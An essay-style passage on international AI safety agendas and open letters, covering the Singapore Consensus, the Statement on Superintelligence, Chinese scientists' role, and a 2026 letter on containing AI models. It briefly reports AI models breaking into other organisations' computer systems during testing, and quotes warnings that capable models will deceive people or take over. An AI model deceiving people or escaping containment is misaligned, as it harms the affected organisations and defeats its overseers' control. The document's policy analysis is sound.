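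More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to agree on what AI safety research should cover. The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the head of MIRI, the institute whose president co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They contributed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

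Song and colleagues left policy out of the agenda and divided the technical work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. Assessment includes making measurements precise and repeatable. If a test of a model's dangerous abilities gives a very different result each time, a cautious regulator has to leave a wide safety margin, which may keep harmless models off the market. Better measurement would therefore help companies as well as the public.

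For building systems, the agenda uses the engineering distinction between verification and validation. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether the specification is what people need. Norbert Wiener's bottle factory would pass verification because it makes as many bottles as possible, as its owner specified, but it would fail validation because the owner needed bottles that people would buy. Much AI alignment research tries to improve validation when nobody can write down everything that people need.

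Control means watching a system in use and stepping in when something goes wrong. The agenda extends this to whole networks of AI systems and to helping society adapt to the changes AI brings.

Song and colleagues say that safety research needs faster investment to keep up with "commercially driven growth" in what AI can do. But they are more hopeful about companies than the *Science* article is. They describe "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors would gain from sharing, and compare AI companies with Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information. No company or country benefits when an AI accident makes people distrust the technology.

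This explains why companies might share findings they already have, but it doesn't explain as well who will pay for new ones. All five companies in the $100 million example share an interest in the detection method, and they still might not develop it. Boeing and Airbus also have regulators who can ground an unsafe aircraft, which gives them a reason to cooperate that AI companies mostly lack.

A critic could fairly say that an agenda so many rivals accept cannot commit them to much. The Singapore document sets no budget, and its list is long enough to include most of what safety researchers might already be doing. Its defenders can reply that a shared list helps governments choose what to fund and gives competing countries something to work on together. This kind of agreement was easy to reach, but the United States and China had few other areas of agreement in 2025.

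The second edition suggests that its contributors came to see the limits of this approach. After another meeting in May 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They concluded that better methods are not enough "without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" to make developers use them. More funding cannot fix a failure to use existing methods, which makes this a notable admission in a document about research.

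The new edition also makes society's resilience a separate area, because efforts to prevent harm have not kept up with misuse and malfunctions. The contributors share this emphasis with Sayash Kapoor and his colleagues. Open-weight models are one reason for the change. The new edition puts them only three to 12 months behind the best closed models, and nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. The contributors want more work on filtering dangerous material out of training data, because this is currently the hardest safeguard for users to remove.

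The contributors also want research on how to verify the work of AI systems that supervise other AI, a problem that hardly existed when the *Science* article came out. Leading developers now use AI this way, including in safety tests, and the people in charge may struggle to check the supervision. Hiring more human checkers might not help if the work is too fast or too complicated for them to follow.

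### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, goes much further than either research document. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed it, as did people from opposing political sides, such as Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

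The main people missing from the signatories are the heads of the leading AI companies. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* says that no leaders of any AI company had signed by October 2025, but the Future of Life Institute newsletter lists the AI executives Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang among the signatories.

Russell says the signatories' proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). This fairly describes the condition about scientific consensus, which resembles the certification he wants for all powerful models. But it does not fit the condition about public support, because the prohibition would remain if scientists proved a superintelligent system safe and most people still did not want one.

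The conditions are also vague. The signatories do not say what share of scientists makes a broad consensus or who would count them. If 90 percent had to agree, a small minority could keep the prohibition in force forever, while a simple majority might include many people who had never studied the problem. The definition of superintelligence varies too. The statement's page describes it as far better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, while Hardin describes it as better than all humans at most of them. A system that surpassed everyone at 60 percent of tasks would be prohibited only under Hardin's definition.

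It is also hard to see how scientists could agree that superintelligence is safe before anyone has built it. Bengio says they must first work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", as he is trying to do with Scientist AI. Engineers trust calculations to show that a new bridge is safe because thousands of earlier bridges have stood up, but nobody has such experience with superintelligence. Researchers would probably have to gather evidence from weaker systems, and they would still disagree about how far it applied.

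A poll the institute published alongside the statement found that 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, while 5 percent supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summed this up by saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" and that experts wanted a ban. But his 95 percent includes people who had no opinion or wanted something else. His claim about experts is even looser, because the signatures show that some eminent experts want a prohibition, not that most do.

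The most common objection, which Dario Amodei shares, is that if responsible companies stop, less responsible ones will build superintelligence. The signatories can reply that they want everyone to stop. That would answer the objection if governments could enforce a prohibition across borders and, most importantly, if China agreed to one.

### Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and other Chinese scientists

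Some of China's most prominent AI scientists favour a ban. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang as signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence. Yao, a professor at Tsinghua University, is China's only Turing Award winner. Zhang leads an AI research institute at Tsinghua and is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

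Both men had supported earlier requests. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they joined Bengio and Russell in October 2023 in convening a meeting near Oxford, where Chinese and Western scientists called for research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks. It was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Noema likens to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. The profiles in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* show that Yao has signed three of the group's statements, from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and that Hinton has signed two.

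Yao and Zhang also co-wrote the *Science* article, with Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises China's State Council. Zhang and Xue helped plan the 2025 Singapore agenda, and Yao joined them on the steering committee for the 2026 edition. Zhang and Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the 2023 sentence on extinction risk.

These scientists have spoken as bluntly as Hinton. Yao warned in 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Zeng told the UN Security Council that in both the short and the long term there would be a risk of AI "replacing and causing the extinction of humankind".

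Yao, Xue and Zeng also have some influence at home, as they are among the leaders of CnAISDA, the AI safety institute that China set up in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the institute to concerns about AI that began with a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. The Chinese scientists' role makes it harder to dismiss the warnings as publicity for American companies or a Western plan to hold China back.

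But the same four names keep appearing, and they may be no more typical of Chinese AI researchers than Bengio and Hinton are of Western ones. Government advisers also don't decide policy. Their signatures are good evidence that American and Chinese experts could agree on what a ban should say, but much weaker evidence that Beijing would accept one. Getting an American president to sign one would be no easier.

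### The containment letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published a letter asking for better ways to contain AI models capable of cyberattacks. It followed several incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' computer systems during testing. Nichols reports that David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who helped draft the letter, told BetaKit the group had consulted people in both AI and computer security. The signatories also include Hadfield and the two researchers who lead the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme.

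They asked for more safety research and more emphasis on containment. In the short term, they wanted developers to keep such models disconnected from the internet, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). They also proposed an international body that would set containment standards and keep a register of failures, which it would eventually make public.

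A register would help because companies have little reason to publicize their failures. If ten developers use similar test environments and one finds a hole, the other nine can fix theirs only if they hear about it. Publishing too early could help attackers use the same hole, which may be why the scientists wanted the details to become public eventually rather than at once.

The letter came a month after six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, had promised the White House that they would take safety measures. The promise was not formally enforceable, and the scientists thought voluntary commitments were not enough. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had said a few days before the letter that the EU's AI Act could already deal with rogue AI, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Her argument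 is reasonable for AI that companies offer in Europe, but less convincing for an unreleased model in an American data centre, which could attack a European hospital before any company had tried to sell it in Europe.

LeCun did not sign. He has argued that the incidents reflect engineering failures and not a threat to human existence. This is a poor objection to the letter, because if bad engineering let the models out, common standards for test environments are the obvious remedy. The signatories could want better containment without thinking that extinction was likely, although some of them do think so. Constantin reports that Hinton told The Guardian, in an interview published the same day, that "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance".

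It is harder to say whether an international body could enforce its rules. The scientists wanted developers to adopt strict containment at once, while governments worked on more formal oversight. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested a "technology stability board" that would also regulate the testing and release of models. The board would need far more power than a register, so governments would find it harder to agree on.

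### Why research gets more support than limits

Research is easier to support than limits on AI. LeCun signed the 2015 letter, which asked for research, but none of the later requests for limits. The pattern is the same at the companies. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta contributed to the Singapore agenda, and the 2026 edition added people from the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. But none of the heads of the leading American labs signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

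Signature totals reflect how many members of the public an organisation can reach more than what researchers think, because anybody can sign online. The prohibition has about four times as many signatures as the pause letter and nearly 12 times as many as the 2015 letter, but an earlier total for the prohibition, 71,390, included 5,000 names from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

In Katja Grace's 2023 survey, the share of machine learning researchers who wanted safety research to get more priority was twice the share who said slower progress would make them most optimistic. Safety research is also much easier to agree to than a limit on AI development. A company can add safety researchers without giving up a product, and a scientist who thinks the danger is remote can still consider the work useful. With a limit, people have to decide how serious the danger is, and someone loses money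 or time.

The gap seems to have narrowed in 2026. By early August, 1,324 employees of AI companies had signed the request for an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI, according to Willison (2026). They included Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, a rival to OpenAI. David Krueger, who co-wrote the *Science* article, told Fortune (2026) that many people probably felt "a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to". If he is right, that would explain why the employees asked for the means to slow down but not for a slowdown, since people who are uneasy for different reasons can agree that they want those means long before they agree on when to use them.
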